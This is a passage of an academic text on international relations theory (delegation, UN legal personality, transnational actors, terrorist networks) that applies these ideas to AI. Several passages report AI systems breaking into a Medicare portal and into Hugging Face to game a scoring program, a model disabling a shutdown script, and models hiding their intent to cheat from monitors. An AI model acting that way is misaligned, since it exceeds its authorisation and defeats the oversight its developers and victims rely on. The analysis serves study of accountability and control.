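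The agency's departments also disagreed. Its Protection Division saw itself as the refugees' lawyer and insisted on their rights, while the regional bureaus paid more attention to relations with governments and were more willing to risk an early return. The division lost influence in Bangladesh, where about 250,000 Rohingya had fled from Myanmar in 1991 and 1992. In 1994 UNHCR stopped interviewing refugees individually about whether they wanted to go home and began registering them for return in large groups. When Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed the camps the following year, most of the refugees it questioned did not know that they could refuse to return.

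Barnett and Finnemore presented normalization of deviance more tentatively than their other mechanisms, and wrote that they knew of no study of it in an international organization. Pressure from states is a simpler explanation for why UNHCR lowered its standard for returning refugees. Bangladesh wanted the refugees to leave, and the governments that paid for the camps did not want to pay indefinitely. Some of the resolutions that lowered the standard came from UNHCR's Executive Committee, whose members are states, so to that extent the staff were following new instructions. The bureaucratic explanation better explains how the staff could regard such returns as consistent with the agency's purpose.

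### The UN as a legal person

Lawyers faced the question of what an international organization is long before political scientists studied delegation. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group in Jerusalem shot dead Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member, but such claims had until then been made by states against other states. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for legal advice, which the court gave in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

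The UN Charter did not say whether the organization was a legal person in international law, so the court looked at the role the Charter gave the UN. The UN had its own organs and tasks, and its members had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The court held that the subjects of a legal system need not be identical "in their nature or in the extent of their rights", and that their nature depends on what the community needs. A state has every right and duty that international law recognizes, whereas the UN has only those that its purposes and functions require.

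The court then concluded that the UN's functions required the power to bring claims, because the UN could not work effectively if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together each time someone injured it. The UN also had to be able to claim on behalf of its staff, since a mediator who depended on his own government for protection might not be independent of it. The Charter did not expressly grant this power, but the court inferred it from the duties the Charter imposed.

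That reasoning explains why the members had to accept the UN's claims, but Israel was not a member and had not agreed to anything. The International Court of Justice answered that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognize. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a commentary on the opinion, points out that this went beyond the Charter. The court was unanimous that the UN could claim for its own losses, and voted 11 to 4 that it could claim for the victim's. Israel paid the UN $54,628 in 1950.

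International organizations gained the power to bring claims without becoming equally open to claims against them. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the disease killed almost 10,000 people. The UN claimed immunity from lawsuits, and American courts upheld it. Legal personality can also protect an organization's founders. Governments tried to hold up the price of tin through the International Tin Council, which ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member governments did not have to pay, because the debts belonged to the council alone. The creditors later settled for a fraction of their claims.

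### Whose act it is

Once international organizations could bring claims, lawyers needed rules on who is responsible for the organizations' actions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on the responsibility of states in 2001 and on that of international organizations in 2011. Neither set is a treaty, though courts often rely on the articles on states. The commission warned that it had found much less practice to support the articles on organizations.

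Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of ministries, armies and other organs counts as the state's own, even if an official exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. The conduct of a private person or company generally counts only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The 2011 articles apply similar rules to an international organization's organs and agents. Their definition of an agent comes largely from the 1949 opinion, which described an organization's agent as "any person through whom it acts".

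These rules are hard to apply to peacekeepers, because a government lends them to the UN but keeps some authority over them. The 2011 articles attribute their conduct to whichever body had effective control of it. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers near Srebrenica made several Bosnian Muslim men leave the Dutch compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the Netherlands was responsible, because by then Dutch officials had effective control of that decision. The court added that the same act could in principle be attributed to both the UN and the state.

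These rules settle one of the harder AI cases fairly well. If a ministry's AI system broke into a foreign portal against instructions, the injured government would not have to prove that a minister ordered it. The ministry would be acting through the system, and a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. Lawyers may dispute whether software can be an "entity" through which a state acts, but they can avoid the question by treating the ministry's use of the software as the relevant conduct.

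The Medicare breach is different because OpenAI is a private company. Nothing suggests that the US government directed its test, so the break-in was not an act of the United States. Two days before the 1949 opinion, the same court held in another case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. An Australian claim would probably fail the "knowingly" requirement, since OpenAI itself did not record the breach until August. The Australian government proposes to fill this gap in international law with a domestic offence aimed at the company.

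The Dutch ruling may be useful where a developer supplies an AI system and a customer gives it instructions. If the system breaks into a computer, a court could ask who was able to prevent the break-in. Only the developer can retrain the model, but the customer may have given it a password or ignored a warning, so both could be responsible.

### From state to developer to AI system

States usually do not delegate authority to AI developers, so the first link is missing from the chain that would run from state to developer to system. The United States did not give OpenAI its authority to build models, so by Hawkins and colleagues' definition the government is the company's regulator, not its principal. A ministry does become a principal when it hires a developer to do a task. The chain may then have as many links as the World Bank's, because the developer's system can pass parts of the work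 to other copies of itself.

The link between a developer and its system looks more like delegation. OpenAI gave its system a task and could stop it at any time, but left the methods open, as a general does when ordering a lieutenant to take a hill. In the theory's terms, OpenAI deliberately gave the system wide discretion, and the break-in showed that the system had more autonomy than OpenAI intended.

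Monitoring carries over well. A developer can record every command its system runs and read the record afterwards, which no government can do with a diplomat. But no staff could read the records of billions of runs, so a developer will probably need other AI systems to do most of the reading, and it will have to check those systems too. Monitoring can also change the behavior it is meant to observe. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for written reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

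Sanctions carry over poorly to AI systems. If the system has nothing to lose, *L* is zero, and no amount of monitoring will deter it from slack that brings any gain. A developer can still interrupt or repair the system based on what monitoring shows. That is enough when the developer notices the slack in time, but it does not discourage the next attempt as a fine or dismissal might.

Some experiments suggest that being switched off is a kind of loss for an AI model. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut its computer down before it had finished. The model disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and did so much more often without those instructions. One explanation is that a model trained to finish tasks treats a shutdown as an obstacle. If so, a threat of shutdown might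 influence the model while it has a task to finish, but the model could respond by disabling the shutdown mechanism.

Training is the nearest thing developers have to a penalty. Unlike a sanction, which changes an agent's incentives but not its preferences, training changes the model itself, so that later copies are disposed to act differently. It is closer to screening, except that member states can only choose among existing candidates, while a developer can change the model it has. In this respect a developer has more power over its system than any government has over a secretariat, though the Baker result shows that the developer can still use that power to teach the wrong lesson.

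The 2026 break-ins resemble the first of Barnett and Finnemore's mechanisms more than they resemble shirking or slippage. The systems made more effort than anyone wanted, and METR thinks the copies that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. UN officials who treat an election as the measure of peace may hold one that makes peace less likely. Similarly, an AI system may break into a company to raise its score if it treats that score as the measure of success.

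However, self-interest can produce the same behaviour. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of a job it can measure, a worker who cares only about pay will neglect the rest. Stopping the reward would help tell the two explanations apart, because a self-interested worker would lose interest in the measure, while an official attached to a procedure would keep following it. The Hugging Face copies persisted while they thought marks were still at stake, so their behaviour fits both explanations.

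Ordinary use is a better test because nobody scores each task and the model's weights usually stay fixed. If a system still cheats to make its work look successful, it is following a disposition it acquired in training, which is more like a bureaucratic routine than a calculation about rewards.

The comparison is limited because officials can read, debate and repeal their rules, while a model's habits are not written down as rules. Barnett and Finnemore also traced both the authority and the dysfunction of bureaucracies to people's respect for rules and expertise, but Services Australia did not defer to the system that entered its portal. Their account of how procedures displace goals therefore applies to these incidents, but their account of why people obey bureaucracies does not, at least where a system acts without anyone's consent.

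### Functional personality for AI

Some writers propose dealing with the missing *L* by giving AI systems legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" liable for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a status. The US states of Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

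Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. A system with property would have something to lose by breaking the law, and it could gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead proposed in 2025 that the law give AI systems duties without making them legal persons. Developers would have to build systems that refuse to break the law for their users. This proposal relies on effective training rather than on the system having something to lose.

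The 1949 opinion offers a way to judge such proposals. The court considered what the UN had to do and which legal powers it needed to do it, rather than whether it resembled a human being or a state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reason about AI systems in much the same way. Erskine notes that formal organizations and intelligent machines share features that individual people lack.

Under the court's test, most AI systems do not need legal personality. The UN needed it because dozens of governments could not easily act as one. A developer is already a single legal person that can sign contracts, sue if someone damages its system, and pay compensation if the system damages someone else. Making the system a separate person could leave victims worse off, because a developer might give it little money and make it solely liable, as the tin council was for its members' debts. Lawmakers could prevent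 this by requiring insurance or by keeping the developer liable too, but if the developer remains liable, there is little need for the system to have its own legal status.

The court's reasoning doesn't support legal personhood for an AI system that has escaped its owner, even though nobody else could answer for what the system did. The court inferred the UN's powers from a charter in which states had given it tasks, whereas an escaped system has no charter and no government has asked it to do anything. The system's victims would need a way to reach its assets, and the law can provide that without making the system a legal person. Under maritime law, for example, a claimant can often have a court seize a ship for unpaid debts or collision damage even if nobody can find the owner. A similar rule could let courts seize an ownerless system's money and rented computers, as long as these were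 in a country willing to enforce the order.

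## Domestic institutions: when outside actors change a state's policy

Unlike an international organization, which has whatever authority its member states gave it, a foreign company, scientist or campaigner has no authority in another country and can change its policy only by winning over people who do. Nye and Keohane showed in 1971 that outsiders sometimes succeed, but they did not explain when. In the early 1980s, for example, peace movements across the West campaigned against new nuclear missiles. They had a lasting effect on security policy in West Germany, some effect in the United States and almost none in France.

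In *Bringing Transnational Relations Back In*, Risse-Kappen (1995), a German political scientist who later published as Thomas Risse, asked why outside actors change a state's policy in some cases and not in others. Their wealth and organization were poor predictors of success. Risse (1999), in *Avances en el estudio de las relaciones transnacionales y la política mundial*, notes that opponents of apartheid got Western governments to impose sanctions on South Africa over the objections of multinational firms. Chemical companies resisted limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer until one of them, DuPont, dropped its opposition.

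Risse-Kappen also narrowed the concept of transnational relations, which had covered almost everything except dealings between states. He limited it to identifiable actors who deal with one another regularly and want a particular policy from a particular state. This excluded flows of capital, foreign television broadcasts and groups in different countries that happen to want the same thing. With the narrower concept, a researcher could check whether an actor got the policy it wanted.

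### Access and winning coalitions

Risse-Kappen argued that an outsider first needs access to a country's political system, through people inside it who will listen. It then needs a winning coalition, with enough allies to get the decision it wants. Both depend on what he called domestic structure, which includes how concentrated power is at the top of the state, how well organized society is, and whether the parties and associations that link state and society seek consensus or fight each other. He combined these features into six types of domestic structure.

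| Type | State and society | Access for outsiders | Effect once inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Centralized state, weakly organized society | Hardest | Profound if leaders are sympathetic |
| State-dominated | Centralized state, weak society with some channels for its demands | Hard | Profound if leaders are sympathetic |
| Stalemate | Strong state and strong social groups that block each other | Hard | Unlikely |
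| Corporatist | Strong organizations that bargain towards consensus | Moderate | Slow but lasting if the main organizations agree |
| Society-dominated | Divided state, strong social groups | Easy | Difficult, because it takes a broad coalition |
| Fragile | Divided state, weak society | Easiest | Unlikely |

A centralized government can refuse visas and keep foreigners away from its officials, but once its leaders accept an outsider's idea, few people can stop them from acting on it. Where power is divided, an outsider can easily find a legislator or agency willing to talk, but so can the idea's opponents.

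We can't tell from this whether outsiders change policy more often in open or closed systems. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of gaining access to a closed system and, once they have it, an 80 percent chance of getting their policy. In an open system, the chances are 90 and 10 percent. They would succeed 8 percent of the time in the closed system and 9 percent in the open one. *Nonprofit Environmental Organizations in World Politics* (1995) claimed that outsiders do better in society-dominated countries because these offer more points of access. That could be true even if Risse-Kappen was right about coalitions, as long as the difference in access is large enough.

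### The same scientists in Moscow and Washington

Matthew Evangelista studied the volume's example of a closed system, the Soviet Union. American and Soviet supporters of arms control had exchanged ideas for years with little effect on Soviet policy, because they could not reach the people who made it. They gained that access after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In 1986 one of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, arranged for American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Advice from such scientists substantially influenced Soviet arms control policy under Gorbachev. Access became easier still as the country opened up, but opposing groups gained it too, and under Boris Yeltsin the same scientists found it harder to influence policy.

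The network had less success in Washington, even though it had always had access there. It wanted the Reagan and Bush administrations to respond to Gorbachev's concessions with ambitious arms control of their own, but it could not build a winning coalition in Congress or among the public.

The comparison is useful because the people and their ideas were much the same in both capitals. But the Soviet state had been just as centralized under Leonid Brezhnev, so its structure cannot explain why policy changed when it did. The timing depended on Gorbachev, who was already looking for alternatives. A realist would add that a struggling economy left him little choice. Risse replied that international pressure usually leaves a government several options, and that outsiders can affect which one it takes. The Soviet case supports that reply, but the evidence that the scientists supplied a policy to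 a leader who wanted one is clearer than the evidence that they changed his mind.

Peter Katzenstein and Yutaka Tsujinaka studied Japanese companies in the United States, an example of an open system. These companies easily reached American politicians and lobbied Congress hard enough to defeat supporters of protectionist laws. American companies in Japan, by contrast, needed their own government's help to enter the market.

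Toshiba's experience shows how a foreign company can find allies. In 1987 the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products, because a subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. American manufacturers that used Toshiba's components lobbied on its behalf. The law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from the subsidiary but barred the parent company only from selling to the federal government.

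Japanese companies succeeded in an open system, which may seem odd if coalitions are so hard to build there. Risse argues that clever outsiders adapt to the country they are in. That is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, since one can attribute any failure to domestic structure and any success to adaptation. A more specific explanation is that the companies mostly wanted to stop or soften laws, while the scientists wanted the government to act. In a divided system, many people can block a bill, so outsiders need fewer allies to defeat it than to pass it.

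International institutions can make it easier for outside actors to gain access to governments and build coalitions. Foreign ministry officials from the European Community's member states met regularly to coordinate policy. Some of them formed a coalition with outside experts on nuclear weapons, against the nuclear industry and several economics ministries. According to Risse, this coalition helped bring France into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and got Germany to tighten its export controls. Shared rules also affect what opponents can argue. Once a government has accepted that nuclear weapons should not spread, a company that wants to export a reactor has to show that the sale complies. However, the governments that join these institutions may already be more willing to comply, as with countries that make promises to the International Monetary Fund.

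### The boomerang

In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink (1998) described how a group can influence a government that refuses to listen to its own citizens. The group sends information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organization to put pressure on the government at home. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang, because a demand that starts inside the country returns to it from outside. They called the groups involved a transnational advocacy network, held together by shared values rather than profit.

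They distinguished four kinds of pressure. In information politics, a network gets facts and testimony quickly to people who can use them. In symbolic politics, it uses an event or a person to represent a larger problem, as when Rigoberta Menchú's Nobel Peace Prize in 1992 drew attention to the rights of indigenous peoples. Leverage politics means getting someone powerful to threaten a government's aid, trade or reputation. Accountability politics means holding a government to its own promises, as Soviet dissidents did with the human rights clauses of the Helsinki accords, which their government had signed in 1975.

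Argentina is one of the successes of outside pressure over human rights. After a 1976 coup, the military government abducted and secretly killed thousands of people. Relatives and local groups passed information to organizations such as Amnesty International, and the United States cut military aid. In 1978 it also held up export finance for a dam's turbines until the junta agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights investigate. By the time the commission came in 1979, disappearances had fallen sharply. Foreign pressure probably contributed, but the junta had also crushed the armed left by then, so it had fewer people to pursue. The clearest result of the pressure was the commission's visit.

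A campaign to stop logging in Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo, failed. Members of the Penan people blocked logging roads in the late 1980s, and environmental groups in Europe, Japan and the United States took up their cause. Their network had information and symbols but very little leverage. In Rondônia, American environmentalists had been able to threaten the World Bank's funding, but no World Bank loan paid for logging in Sarawak. Local politicians profited from timber, and Japan kept buying it.

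Critics objected that scholars had mostly studied campaigns that became famous. A group that never found a foreign ally left no campaign to study, so scholars could not tell from the successful cases how often the boomerang works. Clifford Bob's *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) took up this problem, treating local groups as competitors for scarce foreign support. Western organizations at first turned away the Ogoni, a people in Nigeria's oil region. The Ogoni won support after they emphasized the oil company Shell's pollution more and their demand for autonomy less. Neighbouring peoples with similar grievances received much less attention. Foreign support did not stop Nigeria's government from hanging the Ogoni leader Ken Saro-Wiwa in 1995.

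Other studies compared many countries. Emilie Hafner-Burton's "Sticks and Stones" (2008), which covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, found that governments often improved political rights after public criticism, but killings and torture often continued or increased. Amanda Murdie and David Davis found in 2012 that criticism by human rights organizations did more good when such organizations were also active inside the country, or when other governments and organizations joined in. This supports Keck and Sikkink's view that a campaign needs people both at home and abroad.

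Later work also questioned the boomerang's direction. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns in which international organizations act first and recruit local partners when they meet an obstacle at the international level. This makes it less clear whether the campaigns represent local people. In *Beyond the Boomerang* (2022), Pallas and Bloodgood propose a broader idea, "transcalar" advocacy, in which groups may work at the local, national or international level without following a single path between them.

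### Developers as lobbyists

AI developers are the kind of outside actor Risse-Kappen had in mind. Willetts lists four common ways for a company to lobby a foreign government: through its own government, through an international organization, through the foreign country's embassy, or directly in the foreign capital. OpenAI has lobbied directly in Europe. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The final AI Act does not treat them that way, but it imposes separate duties on their developers.

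OpenAI clearly had access, but it is hard to say how much the company changed the law. France and Germany also wanted lighter rules for such models, partly to protect their own developers. If they were part of a winning coalition, OpenAI may have contributed little to it. In China, gaining access is itself difficult, because a company needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. So the argument applies to AI developers much as it did to Japanese and American companies in the 1980s.

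### Persuading citizens one at a time

An AI system might influence a country's politics by persuading its citizens, without lobbying anyone. The best evidence that it could is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

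Members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had done paid research on them, but the AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the models to the length and speed of human writing did.

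The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits, compared with about 12 when they had to write like people. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI model by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new donation. Among people who answered the political questions again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

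The experiments measured stated opinions and very small donations among paid volunteers, not votes or government decisions. If one adult in twenty had a single conversation like these and reacted as the volunteers did, average opinion in the country would move by about 0.6 points at first and by 0.1 some months later. Repeated conversations might move opinion more, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

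Risse-Kappen's argument would not easily cover even a large change in opinion caused by chatbots, because thousands of people who each talked to a chatbot have not formed a coalition. They may not know that anyone else has changed their mind. Nye and Keohane would have counted this as a change in attitudes, which needs no organization. Risse-Kappen deliberately excluded such diffuse influence, along with that of foreign television.

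An earlier part of Risse's work is more useful here. In the introduction to his collected essays, *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017), he recalls that he first used domestic structure to explain how far public demands affect foreign policy in liberal democracies. That question doesn't depend on where the demands come from, so if chatbots turned a majority against an arms treaty, one could still ask whether the country's parties and legislature would act on the change. But the answer would explain only what happened after people had changed their minds.

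It also matters who chooses what the models argue for. In the experiments, the researchers did. If a foreign government or company did, it would be the transnational actor and the model would be its means. A developer could also decide which positions its models will argue for, and this would be a form of structural power because it would affect every debate in which people use them. If a model leaned one way without anyone intending it, nobody would be pursuing a policy, and Risse-Kappen's argument would have no actor to apply to.

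The argument could apply to an AI system itself if the system had a lasting policy goal and cultivated allies inside a government. The actor need not be human, but it must want something from a state and keep pursuing it over time. A chatbot that answers questions in separate conversations usually does neither.

A chatbot may have access to a country's leader. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used AI chatbots for a second opinion. There is no evidence that their answers changed Swedish policy, and he would still need a parliamentary majority to pass a law. A leader with as much control as Gorbachev had in 1986 would need far fewer people to agree to a change in policy.

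## Terrorist networks: explaining violence without a state

The outsiders Risse-Kappen studied try to persuade a government, while an armed group tries to frighten it, wear it down or replace it. Nye and Keohane's special issue included an essay on such groups, *Contemporary Revolutionary Organizations* (Bell, 1971), which drew on five years of interviews with active and retired revolutionaries in North America, Western Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

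Many of their movements professed loyalty to a world revolution, but nearly all were organized nation by nation, and most wanted to govern a state of their own. Bell wrote that a movement acted as a "counterstate" until other states recognized it, even if it did nothing but fight. Solidarity between movements was usually limited. Those in southern Africa agreed that they had a common enemy, but few coordinated their attacks, and rival movements in Angola fought each other. Bell admitted that he relied on conversations rather than counts, which are hard to get for secret organizations. Nye and Keohane cited his finding as a sign that an organization could work across borders and still belong to one nation.

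Theorists had little reason to revise their theories for revolutionaries who wanted states. Such a movement was a domestic problem for the government it fought. If it won, as Algeria's National Liberation Front did in 1962, it became a government, which the theories already covered. Armed groups also killed few people compared with armies, and security scholars focused on nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War.

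### Distance and the monopoly of force

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Their leader, Osama bin Laden, was in Afghanistan. In *The Globalization of Informal Violence, Theories of World Politics* (2002), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Keohane asked what the attacks revealed about theories of world politics, including his own. He found all the main theories too secular to explain people who expected a reward in heaven for killing civilians, but he left religion to others and focused on geography and power.

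He avoided the word "terrorism" because each side in a conflict defines it to cover only the other side's acts. He used the term "informal violence" for violence by non-state actors who rely on secrecy and surprise to do great harm with few material resources. It becomes globalized when a network can start and control an attack from another continent. In *Worlds in Collision*, Booth and Dunne (2002) kept the word "terrorism" but defined it as a method of using violence or fear against civilians to influence, punish or take revenge. By their definition states can be terrorists too, and they considered them by far the larger producers of terror.

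Before 2001, American strategists thought of safety in terms of distance. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1943 that the United States would be secure if it and its allies controlled the nearby oceans and the coasts beyond them. Long-range missiles made distance matter less in the 1950s, but only a few states had them. A poor country far from any such coast still seemed unimportant, and some realists opposed the Vietnam War for that reason. By the same reasoning, Afghanistan should have been one of the least important places for the United States, yet American forces went to war there in October 2001. Keohane concluded that strategists had to treat space as a carrier of attackers as well as a barrier to them.

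He was right about where a threat can come from, but less accurate about how it arrives. The hijackers needed visas, several of them learned to fly in the United States, and all four aircraft took off from American airports. Long distances had become easier to travel, but the attackers still had to get past border officials who could have stopped them.

Keohane also wrote that states no longer had a monopoly on the means of mass destruction, and pointed out that more people died in the attacks than at Pearl Harbor in 1941. This is limited evidence, because it compares only two days, and states killed millions in the war that followed Pearl Harbor. The monopoly was also fairly recent. Governments licensed privateers to rob enemy ships until the nineteenth century, and the East India Company, a British trading firm, had its own army. Janice Thomson showed in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*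 (1994) that states had to suppress or absorb such forces before theorists could take their monopoly for granted.

Keohane returned to his work with Nye on unequal dependence to explain how a small group could hurt the world's strongest state. Russia had enough missiles to destroy the United States, but gained little power from them because the United States could do the same to Russia. Al-Qaeda's relationship with the United States was unequal in two ways that favored al-Qaeda. It could easily learn about targets in an open society, while American agencies knew little about the network and failed to combine what they did know. Some of its members were also willing to die. Keohane thought these advantages might not last, since the United States was far ahead in money, technology and military force. But he blamed theorists, himself included, for treating power as a single total, as if strength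 in one area would make up for weakness in another.

### Waltz on continuity

In *The Continuity of International Politics*, Waltz (2002) saw much less change. He thought three conditions still governed world politics: the great imbalance of power in favour of the United States, the gradual spread of nuclear weapons, and a steady supply of crises in which the United States was usually involved. In his view, terrorists had ended none of these and had added to the imbalance, because Washington reacted by enlarging its forces and extending its reach. American aircraft were soon flying from bases in the former Soviet republics of Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Waltz thought terrorists could do terrible damage without threatening the survival of a state.

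Sánchez Cabarcas, in *Waltz and Keohane on 9/11 and intervention in Iraq*, describes Waltz as a pointed critic of the Bush administration's response. Waltz argued that the response confirmed his theory, since a state with no equal had used its power much as it liked.

The number of great powers stayed the same, so Waltz was right by the measure he had set in 1979. But the United States, the strongest state, then spent twenty years fighting in Afghanistan, one of the poorest, and the number of great powers gave no reason to expect that. Other realists have tried to explain such decisions by looking at politics inside the state. Laksmana suggests that a neoclassical realist could explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by the pressure neo-conservatives put on Washington. That would explain what a government did after an attack, but not the attackers themselves.

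Keohane and Waltz disagreed less than one might expect. Keohane wrote that the September 11 attacks had discredited talk of the "death of the state", and he expected governments to gain authority as people turned to them for protection. The two disagreed about whether a theory that omits al-Qaeda is simple or incomplete. The omission is a reasonable simplification if the theory is meant to explain the number of great powers, but it leaves a gap if the theory is meant to explain the war in Afghanistan.

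### From the network to its host

One way to keep states at the centre of the explanation was to look for a state that supported the network. Bell had found that most of the movements he could study had headquarters in a foreign country, and he ranked the host states by their attitude, from support to prohibition. Syria eagerly supported the Palestinian group Al Fatah in 1965–1967. France mostly ignored the Irgun, a Zionist group, in 1946–1948, because that suited it. The United States let Cuban exiles stay but made it risky for them to act, and Vichy France banned the Spanish republicans from operating.

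Knowing who shelters a group does not settle who directs it. A host's motives could differ from those of its guests. Syria supported Al Fatah mainly to embarrass Jordan and Egypt, and Al Fatah's leaders knew this but didn't mind as long as the aid continued. A guest could also become powerful in its host's politics. Haj Amin al-Husseini, the grand mufti who had led an Arab revolt in Palestine, fled to Baghdad in 1939 and for a while had almost controlling influence over Iraqi politics.

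After September 2001 governments gave that difference less weight. The day after the attacks, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1368, which affirmed the right of self-defence and warned that those who harboured the perpetrators would be held accountable. Resolution 1373, passed unanimously on 28 September, required every state to deny safe haven to terrorists and to stop their financing, but did not define terrorism. Keohane considered the American return to the Council good evidence for his school, because the Bush administration had shown little interest in international institutions until then. He argued that a binding resolution changes even a cynical leader's calculations. For example, a president whose people sympathize with bin Laden can tell them that defying the Council would do them more harm than obeying it.

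The war in Afghanistan followed the same reasoning. The United States demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, surrender bin Laden. When they refused, it attacked on 7 October and drove them from power by the end of the year. The Taliban lost power for sheltering the people who directed the hijackings, although nobody had shown that the Taliban directed them, which is roughly what the general rules on attribution would have required. Most governments accepted this, though they had been stricter before. *Taking Stock of the Day that Disturbed the International Order* (Molmisa, 2003) reports that many states thought the United States exceeded self-defence in 1986, when it attacked Libya after a bombing in Berlin.

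Since then the dispute has moved to states that neither direct nor knowingly shelter a group. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike the armed group Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent, because the Syrian government was "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Britain, Turkey and Australia made similar arguments. Mexico, Brazil and other states objected that this wording would let strong states decide for themselves when to bomb weak ones. In 2005 the International Court of Justice had rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in Congo because the Congolese state was not responsible for the rebel attacks, but it did not decide whether large attacks by irregular forces could ever justify self-defence. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who favoured an "unwilling or unable" test, reported in 2012 that she had found no case of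 a state clearly saying it followed the test because the law required it.

For theory, the legal outcome matters less than the shift from holding states responsible for sponsoring terrorists to holding them responsible for merely being "unable" to stop them. The state remains in the explanation, but as the place where the terrorists are based and no longer as a cause. Even knowing the place does not always help. Three of the four hijackers who flew the aircraft in September 2001 had belonged to a group in Hamburg. Germany had failed to stop them, but it was plainly willing to help, so nobody proposed to treat it like Afghanistan.

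A state that shelters a terrorist group can also endanger it. David Carter reported in "A Blessing or a Curse?" (2012) that state support did not always help terrorist groups survive. Groups that a sponsor sheltered on its own territory were more likely to be destroyed by force by the state they were attacking. Carter argued that a sponsor knows where the group it shelters is and may trade that information to avoid punishment. Syria, for example, sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, for years, but expelled him in October 1998 after Turkey threatened war. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later.

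### Enemies of the society of states

Al-Qaeda did not fit Bell's description of a state in waiting very well, because its leaders rejected the division of Muslims into nations and wanted to restore a caliphate, a single religious authority over all of them. Barak Mendelsohn built an explanation on these views in "Sovereignty under Attack" (2005). He drew on the English School, which holds that states form a society despite anarchy, with shared rules and institutions such as sovereignty and diplomacy. An ordinary rebel wants to join that society as the government of some country. Mendelsohn argued that al-Qaeda threatened the society as a whole as well as particular states, and that this gave states with little else in common a reason to cooperate. If they responded well, the attack could leave their society stronger.

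Pirates once held a similar position. Molmisa recalls that Keohane compared the condemnation of terrorism after 2001 to the way governments withdrew legitimacy from piracy in the eighteenth century. Any state may try a pirate, whatever his nationality or aims, because he acts on the high seas, where no state rules. Mendelsohn's argument, by contrast, depends on what al-Qaeda wanted.

Events in the months after the attacks support him fairly well. Russia accepted American forces in Central Asia, and Iran helped form a new Afghan government. Molmisa quotes Amitav Acharya's conclusion that states "acted more as states rather than as civilizations". But many governments also had reasons of their own to join. Russia could describe its war in Chechnya as part of the same struggle, and Pakistan got aid and an end to American sanctions. Such motives would have produced much of the same cooperation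 even if al-Qaeda had wanted only to change American policy.

Cooperation also had limits. As Booth and Dunne observe, Western governments deny that states can commit terrorism, and governments in the developing world have denied that liberation movements can, so the members of this society could not agree on who its enemies were. In his 2002 essay, Keohane imagined that the United States might attack Iraq without evidence of its complicity and without UN or NATO support, as it did a year later. He thought such an attack would seriously damage multilateral cooperation.

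Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, complicates the argument further. In 2014 it declared a caliphate and bulldozed part of the border between Iraq and Syria. It then collected taxes, ran courts and issued identity papers. It rejected the states around it, but once it held territory it behaved much like Bell's counterstates. Like a state, it then lost that territory to armies.

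### Secrecy against communication

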